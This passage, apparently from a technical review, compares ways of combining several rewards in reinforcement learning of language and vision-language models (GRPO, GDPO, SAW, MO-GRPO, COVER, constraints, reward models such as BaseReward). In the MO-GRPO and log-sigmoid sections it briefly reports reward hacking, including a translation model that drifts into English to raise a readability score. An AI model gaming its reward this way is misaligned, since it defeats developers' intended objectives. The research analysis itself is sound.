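*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was again more accurate than GRPO, by 1.9 points with the smaller model and 1.1 points with the larger. The smaller model's format score rose from 81.0% to 97.1%, with almost all of the gain coming from multi-turn conversations. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) also reran the comparison and found GDPO 1.3 points more accurate than GRPO with the smaller model but 0.7 points less accurate with the larger.

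In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) obtained the worst result for GDPO. They trained two text-only Qwen3 base models on mathematics with a length limit. They tested GRPO, GDPO and a version that normalises each reward separately and takes a weighted average but leaves out the batch step.

| Training | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 33.3 |
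| Summed rewards, GRPO | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 14.7 |

GDPO left both models less accurate than before training, though at least 97.8% of their answers stayed within the limit. Separate normalisation is unlikely to be the cause, because the version without the batch step did almost as well as the sum. The cause may be the batch step itself. If only one group in 20 has any differences in reward, the batch's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes those few groups' advantages about 4.5 times larger. But Liu and colleagues found that the same step made training more stable, so the drop in accuracy may depend on other settings or on how Jiang and colleagues implemented the method.

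*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, also reports that the first of four GDPO variants failed. This variant used five rewards, and the book attributes its failure to dilution of the correctness signal. That is plausible, since correctness was only one of five equally scaled terms. But another variant ran out of memory, and the logs include no test that isolates the effect of dilution.

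### When a reward has almost stopped varying

GDPO enlarges tiny differences in each reward separately, as GRPO does with a single score. He et al. illustrate this with four rollouts and two rewards, one of which is near its maximum. To apply their example to the photograph, suppose a judge scores four descriptions of the dog for fluency and for useful detail. All four are fluent, and the small differences in their fluency scores are noise. Only the first contains useful detail.

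| Fluency | Detail | Advantage with summed rewards | Fluency, normalised | Detail, normalised | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.71 | −1.41 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.34 | 1.41 | −0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With summed rewards, the detailed description gets by far the highest advantage. Under GDPO, the second description overtakes it because of a difference in fluency that means nothing. (He and colleagues divide by the number of rollouts when they compute the variance. NVIDIA's convention would make every normalised value 13% smaller and leave the order unchanged.)

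Summing can fail too. In another of the paper's examples, the useful reward is only 0.04 for the first rollout, and noise of 0.03 in the other reward completely cancels that rollout's advantage. GDPO would give the same sums as in the table because it ignores the size of each difference.

Jiang and colleagues derive how strongly the combined advantage responds to a small change in one raw reward:

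$$\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial r_{k,i}} = \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{G} - \frac{A_{k,i}^2}{G}\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the reward's weight and $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation in the group. If $\sigma_k$ halves and the normalised advantage stays the same, the response to a given change doubles.

The small constant in the denominator offers little protection. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model to reason about images, describes the constant as a guard against near-zero variance, but in the code on NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO* project page it is 0.0001. If the two unusual fluency scores in the example differed from the average by only 0.001, they would still have 89% of their full effect.

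Yes-or-no rewards are less vulnerable because they cannot vary slightly. Zheng and colleagues show that if each rollout earns a reward with probability $p$, the reward varies within a group of $G$ rollouts with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With four rollouts, that is 88% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 4% when $p$ is 0.99. A format reward that nearly every rollout earns therefore contributes nothing in most groups, but has full strength in the rest. A learned score almost always varies a little, so it has full strength in nearly every group, even if all the responses are equally good. Most of the rewards in NVIDIA's experiments were yes-or-no and none was a learned score, so they are a weak test of this problem.

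### GDPO with images and video

The best multimodal evidence comes from Apple's *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to caption images using three scores from AI judges. The first is the share of a caption's statements that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. The second is the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers. The third is the quality of the language, which counts only if the caption's length is acceptable. The table compares GDPO with GRPO on the summed scores, both with equal weights.

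| Training | Correctness and coverage (DCScore) | Usefulness for answering questions (CaptionQA) | Preference over other captions (CapArena) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed rewards | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

On all three benchmarks, the model scored worse after training with the summed rewards than before. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the sum losing distinctions between captions. The captions also got shorter, which suggests a more specific problem, that the model was avoiding false statements by saying less. When Ye and colleagues kept GDPO but removed the length rule, captions shrank to an average length of 81 and DCScore fell to 39.0. The sum may have given too much influence to whichever score varied most, in which case different weights might have helped.

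Because the three scores are continuous, noise could have harmed GDPO here, but any harm evidently did not outweigh the benefits. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind. Two of the paper's tables give different CapArena scores, −12.0 and −19.0, for what seems to be the same GDPO configuration, so small differences on that benchmark mean little, but the drop to −71.8 is much larger.

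Other multimodal projects have adopted GDPO for tasks with several rewards. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to rewrite a user's request before it goes to an image generator or editor. The editing rewriter also takes the original image as input. For image generation, 30 steps of GDPO after imitation training raised benchmark scores by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The comparison does not include the same training with summed rewards, so it measures the benefit of reinforcement learning as a whole.

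In *EvoGround*, Jung, Zhang and Torresani (2026) train one model to propose events in a video and another to find them. They train the first with GDPO, using rewards for format, for matching the video and for proposing events the second model can find. The second has only format and accuracy rewards, and they train it with ordinary GRPO.

*AesCode* (2026) describes training a model to write code that reproduces the look of a reference image. The training uses seven rewards, not all of which apply to every response, and averages the normalised advantages of only those that apply. A hybrid reward could likewise leave out the verifier when the policy describes the dog.

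## How are the weights of the rewards chosen?

A reward's influence on the policy depends on its weight, how widely its scores vary, and how easily the policy can raise them. A reward with a weight of 0.8 therefore may not matter four times as much as one with a weight of 0.2. Many developers fix the weights before training, either keeping them equal or tuning them by trial and error. In text-only experiments, counting an easy reward only when the answer also earned a harder one raised average accuracy by up to 2.2 points, though more answers then broke the length limit. Recomputing the weights from the scores in each batch gained 0.1 to 1.0 points.

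Suppose half the answers to the triangle problem are right, so the verifier's marks of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5. A learned score for the quality of the explanation has a standard deviation of 2.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted rewards have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the learned score still moves the total more than the verifier does. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the GRPO advantage is

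$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $w$ is a weight and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. This gives 0.62 for the verifier and 0.78 for the learned score. With equal weights, the figures would be 0.20 and 0.98. *MO-GRPO* proves an unweighted version that also covers correlated rewards. If the developer normalises each reward separately before weighting it, as GDPO does, the correlations become 0.97 and 0.24, which is the intended ratio of four to one.

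### When one reward dominates

*MO-GRPO* shows the effect of an imbalance. Its experiments trained a small text-only Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English. An AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalised separately.

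Closing the loophole in the readability score with a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language achieved most of what rebalancing did. When the same model translated into Chinese without the penalty, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after separate normalisation. With the penalty, these shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates became similar, at 71.5% and 74.0%.

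Rewards can also conflict. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small update improves a reward if that reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, averaged over prompts. For a weighted sum $s$, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

In the triangle example, suppose the learned score favours wordy explanations, which are more often wrong, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with the verifier's mark. If both weights are 1, the covariance between the verifier's mark and the total reward is $0.25 + 1.25\rho$, so training lowers accuracy if $\rho$ is below −0.2. With weights of 0.8 for the verifier and 0.2 for the learned score, accuracy falls only if $\rho$ is below −0.8. The covariance changes as the policy changes, so weights that work early in training may fail later.

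### Fixed weights

The simplest choice is to weight the rewards equally, as HARMO does by just adding them together. Other weights may make little difference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained the text-only model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In one set of GRPO runs, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.5 changed accuracy only from 83.5% to 83.6%, and average length from 842 tokens to 831.

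Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, also a text-only model, to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. With a length weight of 0.5, the share of overlong answers across five benchmarks was still 0.9% with GRPO and had risen only from 0.2% to 0.5% with GDPO. With a length weight of 0.25, the share was 2.1% with GRPO and 1.6% with GDPO. They conclude that a model may improve on the easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight.

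However, even a small reward gives the model a reason to shorten an answer if it can do so without making it worse, so obeying the limit at a low weight is not in itself a failure. The weight matters when correctness and the length limit conflict. The training curves are better evidence of a problem, because correctness at first declined while the length reward rose.

A developer can also use fixed weights to correct for differences in the rewards' spread. *MO-GRPO* tested this by measuring each translation reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older dataset, and using those values throughout training. This worked almost as well as normalising within each group, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than continual adjustment. But on other translation data, where the statistics differed between domains, the fixed values made training unstable.

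Lu and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that a fixed weighted sum cannot reach some good compromises. Suppose three possible responses score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two rewards. No response beats another on both rewards, but if the weights add up to 1, the balanced response always totals 0.45 and the better of the other two totals at least 0.5, so training would never favour the balanced one. This matters less if the goal is a high average on each reward, because a policy that alternates evenly between the two lopsided responses averages 0.5 on both.

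### Making one reward depend on another

Instead of lowering the weight of an easy reward, a developer can withhold it until a more important reward reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{important}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues gave an answer the length reward only if it was also correct. The table shows how the total reward changes.

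| Answer | Equal weights | Length weight of 0.25 | Conditional length reward, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Right but long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards are simply added with equal weights, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long right one. The condition removes any benefit from a short wrong answer, whatever the weight. The next table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with average accuracy followed by the share of overlong answers. Before training, these were 68.0% and 54.2%.

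| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

The condition also made the weight more useful as a control. With the condition, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, whereas without it the share barely moved until the weight reached 0.25. At the lower weights, GRPO gained about as much accuracy from the condition as GDPO did. Liu and colleagues write that GRPO failed to turn the looser limit into better accuracy, but this holds only at a weight of 1.

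The share of overlong answers rose most on hard problems, where the model often fails and so has no incentive to be brief. On the AIME competition problems, with a weight of 1, it rose from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. GDPO's accuracy on the same problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, which may be partly because the model could reason for longer.

### Weights that follow the spread

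Some methods change the weights during training. Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), which He and colleagues published in June 2026, assumes that a reward has little left to teach once nearly all responses score about the same. It divides each reward's standard deviation by its mean, over the whole batch, and makes the weights proportional to the results:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

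GDPO misranked the four descriptions of the dog because of trivial differences in fluency. Their fluency scores were 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, and their scores for useful detail were 0.40, 0, 0 and 0.

| Reward | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.02 |
| Detail | 0.10 | 0.173 | 1.73 | 0.98 |

When SAW is used with GDPO, it multiplies the normalised rewards by these weights and by the number of rewards, here two. The first description then gets 3.33 and the second −1.07, so the only description with useful detail scores highest. With GRPO, SAW applies the weights to the raw rewards before adding them.

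He et al. tested SAW on tool calling with two text-only Qwen2.5 models. They compared it with the gradient-based weights of Lu et al., which require a separate gradient for each reward. The table gives overall accuracy and time per training step.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Seconds per step, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55 | 36.27 | 69 / 119 |
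| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41 | 35.60 | 180 / 344 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 | 70 / 122 |
| GDPO | 33.82 | 35.58 | 72 / 124 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93 | 36.43 | 186 / 357 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02 | 36.62 | 73 / 125 |

SAW had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons and added less than 3% to the training time, whereas gradient-based weights added 159% to 189%. SAW improved accuracy by about one point with GRPO on the smaller model and with GDPO on the larger one, but by only 0.20 and 0.08 points in the other two cases. On the larger model, GDPO alone did worse than GRPO alone, so GDPO with SAW beat GRPO alone by just 0.35 points. The researchers repeated the evaluation four times but report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

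They also trained the smaller model to summarise online posts. An AI judge scored each summary out of 10 for quality and out of 10 for brevity. SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same judge scored the summaries in training and in testing, so the test could not show whether the model had learned to exploit the judge.

### Spread is not reliability

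A noisy reward model also gives varied scores, and SAW cannot distinguish that noise from real differences in quality. As the policy improves, SAW can shift weight from a sound verifier to a poor judge. For a yes-or-no reward that a share $p$ of responses earn, the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This ratio is 1 when half the answers are right and 0.33 when 90% are. Suppose a judge gives explanations random scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.21, a ratio of 0.42. Its weight is 30% when half the answers are right, but 56%, more than the verifier's, when 90% are.

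In a simple experiment in *MO-GRPO*, the reward that varies most is also the least informative. A small network chooses among 50 actions whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. One reward adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the true value, and another adds noise of only 0.1. True differences therefore account for about 1% of the variance in the first reward and 99% in the second. GRPO on the sum of the rewards learned the less noisy ones slowly or not at all. Normalising the rewards separately worked better, but it still gives the noisy reward as much weight as the accurate one. The paper acknowledges that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability, and leaves weighting by confidence to future work. Some teams have proposed uncertainty-based discounts, which are one attempt at this.

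SAW has a further difficulty with learned scores, because the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores changes the mean and therefore SAW's weight, although it cancels in GRPO. He and colleagues handle rewards that can be negative by subtracting the lowest possible value, and suggest using the lowest score in the batch if the minimum is unknown. One bad response could then change the weights a great deal. Suppose a batch of 512 scores has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a minimum of −3, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean after subtraction is 1/3. Replacing one average score with −9 would cut the ratio to about 0.12.

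### Weights from gradients

The method of Lu and colleagues asks how much training on each reward would help all of them. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for reward $i$, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise that reward fastest. The weights change at each step according to

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k$$

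where $\tau$ sets how fast they change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, the values of $I$ are 1 and 4. With $\tau = 0.1$, equal weights become 0.43 and 0.57.

This rule also depends on scale, since doubling a reward doubles its gradient. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem because all their rewards were 0 or 1. Noise could still distort the weights, because random variation in a finite batch makes a gradient longer on average.

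In the main experiment, the weight on brevity fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the method reached 83.6% accuracy with an average of 650 tokens, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for equal fixed weights. These figures average the best checkpoints from each run, meaning those that no other checkpoint matched or beat on every reward. In another set of runs with different training settings, however, equal fixed weights reached 83.2% accuracy with only 687 tokens, so much of the apparent reduction in tokens may depend on the settings.

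The same paper tests a simpler method that keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is higher after a checkpoint that improves on the earlier ones. It is the same for every response, so full GRPO normalisation cancels it. The paper still reports a rise from 83.2% to 85.0% with this method in the runs that emphasised accuracy. If the training used standard GRPO, that difference must be due to chance, which gives an idea of how much these results vary between runs.

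The choice of model may matter more than the weighting method. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, including fixed weights, gradient-based weights and constraints. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this loss of accuracy happened only with the fixed weighted sum. Accuracy also fell on every model they tested with seven or eight billion parameters except Qwen3-8B-Base, a version of the model that Lu and colleagues had used for their main results.

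Lu and Jiang propose COVER, which raises a reward's weight only when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On the MATH-500 benchmark, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights. Accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak with COVER and 14.9 points with fixed weights. When all the rewards were already improving together, COVER did about as well as fixed weights, finishing at most 0.02 lower on any reward.

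### Good on all counts

A weighted sum lets a very good score on one reward make up for a bad score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit this by transforming each score before adding it:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry function, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats its reference on one quality. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgements of each quality are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats its reference on every quality.

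Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores both total 4.39 above the references. The probabilities of beating the reference on both are 81% and 45%, so the transformed reward is clearly higher for the first response. The transformed reward also rises only slightly when a response that is already good improves. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one.

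The reference replaces the weight. Lowering it for one quality makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. Wang and colleagues trained a small text-only PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, and compared the sum of transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed sum produced more responses that beat the original model's median on both qualities. Its advantage was largest when the policy had moved far from the original model, where the weighted sum led to reward hacking. In a separate test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without taking the log-sigmoid made no difference, and taking the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt made results worse. The transformation needs a reference for each prompt because Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

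These experiments used PPO, an older training method, but GRPO may undo part of the benefit. When every response to a prompt scores far above the reference, the transformed scores differ only slightly, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which enlarges the differences again. If several transformed rewards are added before this step, GRPO at least preserves the balance between them. GDPO would not, because it normalises each reward separately and so restores the influence of one that has levelled off.

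*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the probability of beating a reference as the reward, without the logarithm. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but when such probabilities are added, a response can score well without being good on all counts. A response with chances of 99% and 5% scores 1.04, while one with two chances of 50% scores only 1.00, although the second is five times as likely to be good on both counts.

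### Minimum standards

Constraints let a developer set a required level for some rewards instead of a weight. Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2023, to stop training from pushing a learned score past the point where it is useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The developer first trains policies to maximise the score, and compares the score with a trusted evaluation to find where real quality stops improving. The developer then trains a new policy towards the score at that point, while keeping the policy close to the original model. Wang and colleagues point out that finding this point requires the trusted evaluation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)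 describes a more general form, with one main objective and minimum levels for the others.

The usual way to enforce a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the main reward $R$:

$$R - \lambda\,(C - d)$$

Here $C$ is a cost, such as 1 for an overlong answer and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the average cost that the developer allows, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if $\lambda$ is fixed, $d$ only adds a constant, so training is the same as with an ordinary weighted sum. To enforce the limit, $\lambda$ has to rise when the policy's average cost is above $d$ and fall when it is below. Suppose the limit is 5% overlong answers, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, and each adjustment adds twice the result of subtracting the limit from the actual share. If 15% of answers are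 too long, $\lambda$ rises to 0.7. If the share then drops to 1%, $\lambda$ falls to 0.62.

GRPO complicates this because it divides the total by its standard deviation. Suppose the main reward and the cost are uncorrelated and have equal spreads. With $\lambda = 1$, each has a strength of 0.71 in the advantage. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the cost's strength only to 0.89 and lowers the main reward's to 0.45. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses this coupling and avoids it by normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so that doubling $\lambda$ doubles the cost's strength and leaves the main reward's unchanged.

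A limit such as "at most 5% overlong answers" is easier to justify than a weight of 0.3. Limits are harder to set for a learned reward model's score, because a minimum of 4 may be strict for one prompt and lenient for another.

### Weights in multimodal training

The experiments on SAW, MO-GRPO, gradient-based weights, COVER and the log-sigmoid transformation all used text-only tasks. Multimodal teams have mostly used fixed weights (as in MM-Eureka), conditions (Argos and BalCapRL) and preset schedules (SophiaVL-R1). Like the log-sigmoid transformation, the VLAA-Thinker models' reward on open-ended questions levels off for responses far above a reference.

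SAW would need changes to work with a hybrid reward that scores each prompt with only one signal. If the policy solves 20% of the geometry problems, the verifier's standard deviation is twice its mean. If the policy's descriptions of photographs score 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio for that signal is 0.125, and SAW would give the verifier 94% of the weight. If these weights were applied after normalisation, they would make the updates from geometry 16 times as strong as those from photographs. They would therefore set how much the policy trains on each task instead of how a single answer is judged. If the weights were applied before full GRPO normalisation, the normalisation would cancel them.

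## Could one better reward model do the job instead?

With a single reward model, a developer would not have to write and test a verifier for every task. HARMO's run with only a reward model had weak results, but this may be due more to the model it used, Skywork-VL Reward, than to relying on a single reward model. Newer reward models are more accurate, but they still do much better on some tasks than on others. When researchers used one of them to train a small multimodal model, the trained model got better at conversation and slightly worse at mathematics. The strongest evidence for a single reward comes from text-only training, where using a reward model with ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and code about as much as using a verifier with mathematics prompts.

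### Captions and broader training data

Skywork-VL Reward traces multimodal reward models trained on human feedback to LLaVA-RLHF, a 2023 project. Its developers also proposed factually augmented RLHF, which gives the reward model extra information such as image captions. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the reward model can catch a response that describes a blue one by comparing the response with the caption. This helps a reward model that tends to neglect the image, but only with details the caption covers.

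Skywork-VL Reward relies on varied training data instead. Human annotators compared about 50,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the rest of the data came from three public datasets, which the team filtered. Training starts with multimodal pairs and adds text-only ones later. On VL-RewardBench, which covers general questions, hallucinations (false details about an image) and reasoning, the model ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 48.0% for its base model.

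It can also help on checkable tasks. The team used it to choose preference pairs for training another multimodal model, whose MathVista score rose from 69.2% to 73.5%. Pairs chosen by the original Qwen model raised the score only to 71.2%.

In one of the paper's examples, two solutions both find the correct area of a sector of a circle, so a verifier would give both a 1. The reward model gives one solution 5.86 and the other, which rambles and keeps repeating "wait", −15.5. If we read the gap as a Bradley-Terry probability, the second solution has only about a one in two billion chance of being preferred, even though the two differ mostly in style. The example also fits poorly with Gulhane and Indurthi's view that this reward model favours wordy explanations, though an example picked by the model's developers is weak evidence either way.

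### What BaseReward's comparisons found

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of building a multimodal reward model. One outputs a score directly, another writes a critique and scores that, and a third reads two responses and writes which is better. On VL-RewardBench, the direct scorer was right 75.6% of the time and the critique model 62.8%. R1-Reward, a version of the third design that reasons at length, reached 71.4%. But on Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward beat the direct scorer 82.2% to 64.5%, with its largest leads in safety and coding.

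That lead is doubtful. R1-Reward's original evaluation always showed the better response first, and the DT2IT-MRM team measured only 53.0% when it retested the model. R1-Reward also often got stuck in loops and gave no readable verdict, which may explain part of the drop.

BaseReward uses the direct scorer, mainly because it is simple and fast. Replacing the scorer's single output layer with two layers raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%, but adding a third lowered it to 71.4%. This erratic pattern suggests that some of the gain is luck. BaseReward also reports results on benchmarks that were used to make these design choices, so its final scores probably overstate its performance somewhat.

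The training data had a clearer effect. The team trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets. The one trained on MMPR, which has two million multimodal pairs, ranked 95.5% of hallucination pairs correctly but only 60.7% of reasoning pairs. A model trained on another dataset scored 68.6% on reasoning but 38.2% on safety. None of the 11 models scored above 57.2% on coding.

A model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs did surprisingly well, averaging 71.5% across three multimodal benchmarks, compared with 64.0% for the one trained on MMPR. The team credits the safety and mathematics examples in the text data. The result may also mean that many of the benchmark questions can be answered from the text alone.

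Adding multimodal pairs did not improve judgements of text-only responses, and text-only language models trained on the same text pairs did better. The BaseReward paper therefore recommends using a separate reward model for prompts without images, as MiMo-VL does, rather than one model for everything.

Averaging the scores of two reward models reached 82.6% across the multimodal benchmarks. Weighting each model by its average score gap, as a measure of confidence, gave 80.4%. A model can have large gaps simply because its scores cover a wide range, so the raw gap is a poor guide to how much to trust the model.

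### Better scores, still uneven

The final BaseReward used 2.8 million pairs, while the later DT2IT-MRM used 929,000. Its developers gave GPT-5.2 a reference answer and had it score responses side by side and one at a time, keeping only pairs on which the two methods agreed. They also used their own reward model to find and correct doubtful labels in public datasets. Cleaning this data mattered more than adding more of it. Adding the public datasets uncorrected lowered overall accuracy across three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding the corrected versions raised it to 80.5%.

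The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| BaseReward | 68.55 | 92.19 | 81.82 | 82.16 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 63.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 83.5 |

Nearly all the progress is in hallucination and reasoning. BaseReward is 24 points more accurate on hallucination than on general questions. On Multimodal RewardBench, it ranked 82.7% of mathematics pairs correctly but only 50.3% of coding pairs, which is no better than guessing.

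DT2IT-MRM points out that BaseReward's figures also contradict each other. Other models' scores imply that VL-RewardBench has 181 general, 749 hallucination and 317 reasoning pairs. With those counts, BaseReward's three category scores would give an overall accuracy of 86.1%, not the reported 82.16%. If the reasoning score is wrong, it should be about 66%. No one can check this because the model is not public.

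DT2IT-MRM's progress carries over to choosing answers. Its developers drew four answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the MM-Vet benchmark, choosing with DT2IT-MRM raised the result from 57.8 to 58.7, while choosing with Skywork-VL Reward lowered it to 54.9.

### BaseReward alone, a rule alone, or both

The BaseReward team also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on questions about visual details, charts and reasoning. All the questions had known answers, so a rule, BaseReward or both could score responses to the same prompts. The last two columns are conversation benchmarks.

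| Reward | MathVista | Hallucination | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.8 | 43.1 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Rule alone | 63.1 | 46.3 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| BaseReward alone | 60.9 | 45.4 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 47.5 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

The rule helped with mathematics and hurt conversation, and BaseReward did the opposite. BaseReward alone lowered the MathVista score by only nine answers out of 1,000, which could be chance. The 3.4-point difference between BaseReward alone and the combination is less likely to be chance. The combination was also the best or joint best on eight of the nine measures in the full comparison.

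The combined reward is 1 for an exact match with the known answer. For any other answer, it is BaseReward's score, which the Bradley-Terry function converts to a number between 0 and 1. A right answer therefore always gets the highest reward, but a wrong one can come close. In the earlier HERO example, two right answers scored 5 and 1, and two wrong ones scored 4 and −2. With this combined reward, they would get 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.12. Full GRPO would then give the wrong answer that scored 4 an advantage of +0.55, almost as much as the right answers' +0.59. HERO gave that wrong answer −0.78. The design still did well in this test.

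### One verifier for many subjects

A developer can also train a verifier that covers more subjects. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to compare the end of a response with an expert's reference answer and reply yes or no. They trained it on 160,000 judgements from a 72-billion-parameter model, which assessed responses that a policy generated during reinforcement learning. The verifier covers subjects such as medicine, law and economics, but only in text.

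The reward can be the verifier's verdict or the probability it assigns to the answer being right. If the verifier replies "no" with a probability of 70%, the probability-based reward is 0.3. Using probabilities raised accuracy on multi-subject questions from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training method, but made no difference with another. Probabilities can help only if the verifier's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, so calibration matters here too.

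The next table compares the verifier's yes-or-no reward with a rule that checks whether the response contains the reference text. Each cell gives accuracy on mathematics, then on questions from many subjects.

| Training questions | Rule | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 / 26.2 | 63.4 / 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 / 20.1 | 63.6 / 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 / 16.9 | 65.0 / 35.0 |

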